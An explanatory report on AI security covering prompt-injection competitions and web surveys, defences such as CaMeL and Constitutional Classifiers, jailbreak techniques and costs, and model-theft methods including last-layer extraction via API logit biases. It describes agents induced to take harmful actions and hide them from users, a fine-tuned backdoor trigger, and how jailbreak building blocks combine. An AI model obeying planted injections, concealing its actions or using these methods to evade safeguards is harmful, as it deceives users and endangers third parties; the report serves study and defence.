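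The rates are higher than 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), presumably because the paper divides successes by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. The gap between the columns is widest for prohibited actions, such as forbidden purchases, which an agent's tools make possible.

The organisers then repeated a selection of 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models. With one attempt per goal, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the goals, and with ten attempts, most models came close to 100%. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so an attacker starting from nothing would do worse.

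A second competition, whose results were published in March 2026, concentrated on indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

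Prompt injection attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. The rate was 4.8% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of all. Kimi and Gemini scored about the same on a difficult science test, so general ability doesn't explain the gap. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more.

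Because of the concealment rule, these figures understate how often the agents did what the attacker wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions for its final answer in about 53% of those cases, which gives

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 8.5%

The second figure was about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the model must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A user who read only the final answer would often have had no warning. The agents' activity logs recorded the actions, but the logs are long and few people read them.

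In other ways, the contest was easier for attackers than real life. They could see the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for. A criminal who plants text on a web page usually knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The two competitions also used different models and scenarios and counted successes differently, so the difference between 27.1% and a few percent a year later doesn't measure how much models improved.

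### Attacks that work on several models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues repeated 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, was 16%, which suggests that Google had made real progress since the previous version.

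Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, but none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, highlights the same one-way pattern. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant one, which anyone can pay to use.

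Some attacks also worked in many settings with only a few words changed. One group of 63 attacks used the story that the agent was inside a simulation with its own control panel, and these worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. A developer can train a model to recognise this particular story, but its wide success suggests that the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions.

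### Figures from system cards

AI companies now publish some prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat's summary of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

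If each attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts. Since more than a fifth of the attacks were still failing after 200 attempts, some situations must be much harder to exploit than others, which an average rate doesn't show. An operator who knew which situations were easy to exploit could keep the agent out of them.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. In the same system card, adaptive attacks on coding tasks, in which the attacker learns from failures, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). Percentages from different system cards can't be ranked together. The older Opus 4.6 scored 0% in the earlier coding test, so the later test was probably harder.

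### What is on the web

Competitions show what skilled people can do with prompt injection. Several groups have searched public web pages for injections to find out whether anyone is attempting them outside contests.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on web pages. Its researchers searched monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each containing two to three billion pages, for typical phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Gemini to classify whether each matching passage was aimed at an AI system, and people checked the results. Most initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

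The genuine injections included pranks that changed an assistant's tone, helpful notes for AI summaries, and text promoting a business. Some were instructions for AI agents to stay away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer, but they were crude and looked like experiments. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media.

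Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, did publish totals. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. An injection could have more than one purpose:

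| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Promoting a product, person or website | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

In Common Crawl, site owners had put about 81% of the injections on their own pages, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that crawl their sites, rather than an attack on people who use AI assistants. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, two thirds already contained an injection then.

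*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more hostile cases. It lists 22 techniques for hiding or wording injections, such as invisible text, encoded instructions and commands repeated in several languages. A page advertising military-style glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Other pages contained instructions for agents to send money or buy running shoes. The most common aims were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content checks (9.5%).

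Unit 42 says attackers are using prompt injection, but it knew of no confirmed success against a working AI ad reviewer. Its figures classify injections by what the text was meant to do, so a hidden request to delete a database counts as data destruction even if no agent ever reads it.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections they found by giving the pages to 13 models in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was invisible to human readers, so a hidden instruction looks like part of the article. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The models had no tools, so these trials can't show how often an agent would take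 a harmful action.

| Evidence | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition | About 1.8 million, on simulated agents | More than 62,000 |
| 2026 competition | About 272,000, on simulated agents | 8,648 |
| EchoLeak | Researchers' tests on a real product | Worked; no known victims |
| Google | Malicious injections up 32% | Not measured |
| Unit 42 | Injections on live websites | None confirmed against ad reviewers |
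| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 on live websites | 81 of 5,200 laboratory trials |

The web studies would miss a careful attacker. Google's study and the one by Khodayari and colleagues both began with lists of familiar phrases, and the EchoLeak email succeeded partly because it avoided such phrases. Web archives also exclude private email and company documents. The low quality of the injections found so far is good evidence about amateurs and website owners, but weak evidence about professional criminals.

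### Training against attacks

Developers can train a model to ignore injections by giving it examples of them. Writing enough examples by hand takes too long, so developers use an automated attacker, usually another language model that receives a reward whenever its injection works. They then train the first model on the successful attacks.

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a better attacker produces a better-defended agent. They used two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

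The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learned to copy what it had done on the same task without an attack. In reinforcement learning, it tried the task and earned a reward only if it finished the user's task and ignored the attacker's. They tested the agents on 40 new tasks against three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The table shows the success rate of the most effective attack and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

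| Model and training | Attacks from | Hijacked at worst | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 47.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, supervised | RL-Hammer | 15.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen, supervised | PISmith | 12.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 27.5% | 25.8% |
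| Llama, supervised | RL-Hammer | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Llama, supervised | PISmith | 20.0% | 16.5% |

The larger collection produced the more easily hijacked agent in three of the four comparisons. Only one of the differences is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other three are one or two tasks out of 40. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen model on them. Training on either collection therefore still made that model safer than no training. The experiment casts doubt on judging a defence by the number of attacks used to build it.

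He and colleagues think the attack programs kept rewording the same few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both programs reward only variety in wording, and RL-Hammer could earn that reward by changing capital letters. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn little about any other.

Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward:

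reward = success × (1 − E)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. E measures, from 0 to 1, how completely the techniques already in the collection explain the new attack, so a reworded old technique gets almost no credit. Prewritten attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models, but attackers who revised their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

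Training agents to resist injections usually made them less useful. Without any such training, Qwen completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama 40.2%. Supervised training made both agents harder to hijack than reinforcement learning did, but Llama then completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks. An agent may learn to give up whenever a document contains something that sounds like an order, as many harmless documents do. PIPETTE avoided this on Qwen by teaching the agent to check whether each action served the user's request and by giving it feedback on individual tokens as well as a reward for the whole attempt. Qwen completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks after this training.

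Training larger models to resist injection hasn't always been enough either. The 2026 competition included SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained specifically to resist it. SecAlign-70B was one of a group of open models that were generally easier to attack than Claude and GPT models.

### Filters and confirmations

A filter examines incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. It is easy to add to an existing product, but it has to distinguish attacks from ordinary writing, which is also full of instructions. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter because it was worded like office email. Strict filters can block harmless text. More than half of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl weren't injections. A filter that discards a whole email because of one suspicious sentence also discards whatever the user needed from it.

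Published success rates for defences can also be misleading, because a test with a fixed list of old attacks mostly measures whether the defender has already seen those attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks specifically for defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate, and broke those defences.

Google combines several methods in its office products. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes AI-based filters, a model trained to ignore embedded commands, and fixed rules that clean up web addresses and limit which tools an agent can use one after another. Some actions also need the user's approval. Clever wording can't override the fixed rules, and staff can change them quickly when a new attack appears. Gavish says that training the model to ignore embedded commands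 has reduced successful attacks without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures. Gavish also writes that injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

Asking for approval takes the user's time, and people who have to approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the requests. Asking probably works best for rare and serious actions, such as sending money or sharing a file outside the company.

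### Separating commands from data

Some designs accept that a model may obey an injection and try to make sure that this does little harm. The best-known is CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explain how it divides the work:

- A planning model sees the user's request but none of the outside material. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
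- A quarantined model reads the emails, web pages and other untrusted text. It can extract information from them, but it has no tools and can't change the program.
- An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks every use of a tool against security rules.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to a colleague whose address is in a recent email. The planning model writes steps for finding the address and sending the file. If the email contains a hidden order to delete the user's documents, the order has no effect because the program has no step for deleting anything. If the attacker has replaced the colleague's address with another one, the interpreter tracks that the address came from an untrusted email, and a suitable rule can stop the report from going there.

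*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, while agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and reports that CaMeL was much more secure than marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request after it, or limiting the agent to the tools it needs. The paper predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

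Separation also has limits. Someone has to write security rules that are strict enough to keep data in but loose enough to allow legitimate work. The rules must also cover every way data can leave the system. In EchoLeak, the data left when a browser loaded an image in the answer, so checking only the agent's use of tools might have missed it. A planted falsehood can still get through, because the quarantined model may report it as fact.

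Hiding untrusted text from the model that plans an agent's work reduces the agent's usefulness most when the user wants it to act on what it reads. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to fix all the open bugs can't say in advance which files it should change or which commands it should run, because that depends on bug reports written by strangers. A planning model that never sees the reports can't plan the work in detail. Letting the reports shape the plan makes the assistant useful again, but it also lets the strangers influence what the assistant does.

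## Jailbreaks

Unlike an indirect prompt injection, a jailbreak needs no planted text, only a user who tries to get past the model's own training.

### Why refusals can be bypassed

Pretraining teaches a model whatever its training text contains, including a good deal of chemistry and computer security. Post-training makes the model likely to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Refusal is only a learned tendency, and a jailbreak is an input that weakens it enough for the model to answer.

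In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two features of safety training, one of which they called "competing objectives". Developers train a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and they penalise it for refusing harmless ones. An attacker can therefore add an innocent-looking instruction, such as to open the answer with an agreeable phrase or to avoid the usual wording of a refusal. If the model complies, it has already begun a helpful answer, and in its training text a refusal rarely follows such a start.

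Wei and colleagues' other explanation is that pretraining covers far more situations than safety training. A model may be able to interpret a request in a rare language or a simple code even though its safety training included hardly any examples of refusing requests in that form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to combinations of techniques. A model that resists each of several techniques separately may still fail when an attacker combines them, because its safety training never covered the combination.

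Developers can add more examples to safety training, but they can't cover every form a request might take. Competing objectives are even harder to remove, because a model that stopped following innocent-looking instructions would be useless.

### Common techniques

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research non-profit FAR.AI, divides jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which make more than 100 million different attacks even with restrictions on which blocks can go together. Most of the blocks were adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are ways of carrying the harmful request, for example inside a story or a half-finished technical document. Another 21 add something to the request, such as a false claim of authority or invented earlier messages in which the assistant complied. Seventeen change its form by translating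 it, encoding it or turning it into an image, and six are fixed follow-up messages that mostly ask for more detail.

Developers tend to block exact prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues wrote new versions of the tricks behind them. They left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, which are often more powerful but more complex and expensive.

### Universal jailbreaks

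A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. A lucky choice of words may be enough to get one forbidden answer, but someone who wants help with a weapon or a long intrusion needs many answers. Without a universal jailbreak, they would have to find a new trick for each refusal.

Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looks for attacks that work across a range of requests and extract answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

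Some jailbreaks make the model worse at the task it is asked to do. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a team at Anthropic applied two jailbreak methods to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the refusals this way may receive confident but wrong instructions, though the gap between the two scores suggests that better methods could reduce accuracy less.

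The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks like the one security teams use for software flaws. The scale would account for how much ability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### Tests with fixed requests

The simplest way to measure resistance is to send every model the same harmful requests and count how many each one answers. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also tests models on harmless requests about the same subjects. Its index averages the two results, giving more weight to refusing the harmful requests.

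Jailbreak success rates depend heavily on whether the attacker can send more than one message. When Cisco tested 15 closed models, single messages succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. Over several messages, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points, while three Amazon models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations. Turning on reasoning in one version of Grok lowered its multi-message rate by about 45 percentage points, so two products built on the same model can differ greatly.

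Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for models released in November 2026. The percentages are the chance that one attempt gets help with a weapon, using a mixture of single-message and longer attacks:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success on the biological questions after about 24 attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 against Gemini 4 Neon, a difference that would only briefly delay a patient attacker.

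Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, which have paid out more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024. In the latest, held in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Competitions and bounty programmes, which pay people for jailbreaks they report, bring in methods that a fixed test would miss, but participants put in only as much effort as the prize is worth.

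### What a universal jailbreak costs

Timm and colleagues estimated the price of finding a universal jailbreak by automated trial and error. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of their jailbreak building blocks, and 500 that experts had put together, on four leading models. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, and explosive weapons.

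| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, and the experts hadn't tailored them to any one model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the $14,000 as a statistical minimum, which applies only to someone searching in the same way with the same tools.

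That restriction matters because Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak in the older GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute had found one for cyberattacks in six hours. A zero in the table therefore means that a model resists well-known techniques. This is a real achievement given how badly the other two models did, but it is little evidence that the model would resist a skilled person who adapts.

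### Expert hours

The Institute measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that such expertise was hardly necessary in the Institute's early tests of four models, where basic techniques produced harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when the testers repeated them five times.

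The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. Breaking the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse took ten minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

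The Institute's 2026 results concern cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, by the security vendor Penligent, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours, and they didn't seem to reduce the model's skill at hacking. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before launch, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

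| Model and subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Earlier model in the 2025 comparison, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, cyberattacks | Hours, in some cases |

These figures are more informative than a success rate because they allow for an attacker who learns. But each comes from a single test by a small team, and the 40-fold improvement is based on only two models. Testers may also have help that criminals lack. For one set of tests on its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the Institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. An outsider without this help would probably take longer to get past the safeguards.

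Automation could make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues left it out, along with other adaptive attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Much of the improvement has come from separate programs that supplement the model's own refusals by checking the conversation. Anthropic's version is the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system with two classifiers, both smaller language models. One checks the user's message before the main model answers, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content on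 a subject is acceptable.

Outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the 2025 system. It increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues say these drawbacks limited its use.

Two kinds of jailbreak could get past a defence that checked prompts and answers with separate classifiers. In the first, attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, which got it past the input classifier. In the second, they had the model answer in metaphors or use innocent names for chemicals. The output classifier missed these answers because it checked them without the question that gave the words their meaning. The new design uses an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question.

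Running a language model over every exchange is expensive, so the final system, published in January 2026, begins with a much cheaper check called a linear probe. The probe uses the activations that the main model has already computed at each token t:

p(t) = σ( W · ψ(t) + b )

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. Averaging over neighbouring tokens stops a single odd word from blocking an answer. If the score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate exchange classifier also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

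Anthropic paid testers to find ways to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as complete as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
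|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, small then large | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. If the system in the first row added about as much computation as the original system did (23%), the final one adds less than 1%.

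The evidence for greater security is weaker. The final system withstood about 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. But at the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and a system no more secure than the first would have had one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and payments also changed between some tests. Paid testers found no method that got the system with two exchange classifiers to answer every question, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

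The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's own rerun of the older design, where the refusal rate was 0.073%. One refusal in 2,000 exchanges would hardly bother most customers, but biologists may notice more. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly tests models on biology questions, some hazardous and some harmless but close to the boundary. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless questions in October 2026 and about 57% in early November. An average over all traffic hides these results because few people ask such questions.

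### Why the gains are uneven

The best defences cover only a few subjects. Anthropic's constitution in these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, and a classifier trained on that subject does not block a request for a fraudulent email. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, put the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The six hours needed for GPT-5.5 suggest that OpenAI has since strengthened its defences against cyberattacks, although the models and requests were different.

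Developers concentrate on biological weapons partly because a single success could kill many people. Requests for help with these weapons are also easier to block without annoying legitimate users, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Security staff, however, look for software flaws every day, and a filter strict enough to stop every criminal would also block their requests.

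A newer model can resist jailbreaks better on one subject without improving on others. Of Timm and colleagues' expert attacks, ten were universal for biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

Companies also differ in how much they spend on defences. Davies said that the latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours to break. A model's general ability makes little difference to how well it resists attacks. In data from the 2025 agent competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that scores on a hard science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Attackers can try several companies' models, so one company's strong defences protect the public only from misuse that the other companies' models can't yet support.

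### Openly released weights

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing. The UK AI Security Institute describes this as cheap and basic, which makes sense if refusal is a tendency added late in training to a model that already contains the knowledge to answer. Users can also switch off any separate classifier, so Artificial Analysis tests open models without classifiers. The developer can't recall or patch copies already downloaded. Davies estimates that open models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

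Weak safeguards can also be a developer's choice. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports jailbreak success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. DeepSeek could have blocked that jailbreak on its own service, though not for people who run their own copies.

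A developer could instead remove dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge for a jailbreak to release. The Institute says early evidence for this is promising, but it is unclear how precisely it works. Without such a method, safeguards on closed models mostly delay access to dangerous abilities. The Institute's 2025 report estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so the delay could last roughly that long before an open model offered the same ability without safeguards.

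### How jailbreaks differ from poisoning

Poisoning often harms the people who use the model, whereas the harm from a jailbreak falls mostly on third parties. The jailbreaker gets what they asked for and so has no reason to report the problem.

The developer of a hosted model can also detect jailbreaking from its own records, because every attempt passes through its servers and an attacker who needs hours of trial and error leaves a long series of suspicious requests. The company can close the account, study the messages and train its classifiers on them. A data poisoner, by contrast, may leave no trace except some ordinary-looking pages in a very large crawl. The developer loses this advantage over jailbreakers if they experiment on a downloaded model, and keeps less of it if they spread their attempts over many accounts.

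Repairs can also be much faster. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version of the model that rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when OpenAI's separate classifiers were off. SecureBio reported this on 30 October and had updated versions a week later, and the revised model refused every such request. The system had already refused these requests when the classifiers were on, so customers would have been protected before the repair.

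A quick fix for a jailbreak may be narrow. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the Institute broke GPT-5.5, but the Institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked. Blocking known jailbreaks also does nothing about a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted by fine-tuning, which made a model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. To a user, such a trigger would look like a very reliable jailbreak, and the developer could block it only after seeing someone use it.

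## Model theft

A model thief wants a copy of the model, while a jailbreaker wants particular answers from it. The thief can work out the weights from the model's answers, train another model on those answers, or steal the files that contain the weights. Researchers have worked out exact weights only for small models and for one layer of larger ones. Training on the answers produces an imitation, and AI companies have accused rivals of copying their models this way on a very large scale.

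### Solving for the weights of a small model

Many companies let customers query a model through an application programming interface (API), which connects the customer's software to the model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries a thief may need. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no decisions. A lender, for example, might enter d facts about an applicant and get back the probability that the applicant won't repay:

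probability = σ( w(1)x(1) + … + w(d)x(d) + b ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Each x is a fact written as a number, each w is a weight and b is a constant. The attacker chooses the facts and sees the probability. Reversing σ turns each answer into a linear equation:

w(1)x(1) + … + w(d)x(d) + b = log( probability / (1 − probability) )

The model has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 sufficiently different queries give the attacker enough equations to solve for all of them and recover the lender's whole model. Suppose d is 2, and the attacker sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the answers are 26.9%, 73.1% and 11.9%, the right-hand sides of the equations are about −1, 1 and −2. The first equation gives b = −1, the second then gives w(1) = 2 and the third gives w(2) = −1.

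Tramèr and colleagues copied a series of these models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. The number of queries depends only on how many facts the model uses, so a lender's model is no harder to copy if the lender spent years collecting repayment records. The researchers also copied models on Amazon's service and on a smaller one, BigML, though they had trained those models themselves to stand in for a victim's.

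Copying a neural network takes more queries because its equations aren't linear, so the attacker has to fit the copy gradually. For a small network with 2,225 unknown numbers, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Companies could hide the probabilities and return only the decision, but Tramèr and colleagues still copied several kinds of model from decisions alone, using up to 100 times as many queries.

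A copied model can make other attacks easier. In one study, the target model recognised the faces of 40 people. Researchers would have needed about 800,000 queries to reconstruct all the faces from the model directly. Copying the model first took 41,216 queries, and they could then reconstruct the faces on their own computer.

### Recovering the last layer of a language model

These methods don't work on a whole large language model, which has far more weights and a more complicated structure. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found that they could still recover its last layer. For a prompt p, the model first computes a list of h numbers, g(p). The last layer, a grid of numbers W, then turns this list into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

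scores = W · g(p)

A final step converts the scores into probabilities. The model's width, h, is much smaller than its vocabulary. Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, had widths of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W. If a model had three tokens and a width of two, all its scores would lie on one flat plane in three-dimensional space, and any two different directions on that plane would be enough to describe every other output.

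An attacker can find the model's width, h, by sending more than h random prompts and counting how many of the resulting lists of scores are independent of one another. When the researchers tried this on a version of Pythia, the count levelled off at about 2,048, the model's true width. Rounding errors keep the extra lists from being exact mixtures of the others, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in how much the scores vary in each new direction.

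The same calculation recovers W itself, apart from one ambiguity. For any invertible h-by-h grid G,

W · g(p) = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(p))

Both sides give the same scores, so the attacker can't tell W from W · G.

Commercial services didn't show customers every score. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push unlikely tokens into the top five. If y is the reported log-probability, z is the original score, B is the bias added to token i, and R is a token that was already at the top, then

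z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

Each query reveals four scores relative to R, and repeating it across the vocabulary reveals the rest. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested the method on its models:

| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | About $2,000 (estimated) |
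| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | About $8,000 (estimated) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers didn't extract the last layer of either GPT-3.5 model. A model's width gives a competitor a clue to its total size, which companies often keep secret. The researchers saw no other immediate practical use for what they had recovered, and no obvious way to reach the layer before the last one, because the steps between layers aren't linear.

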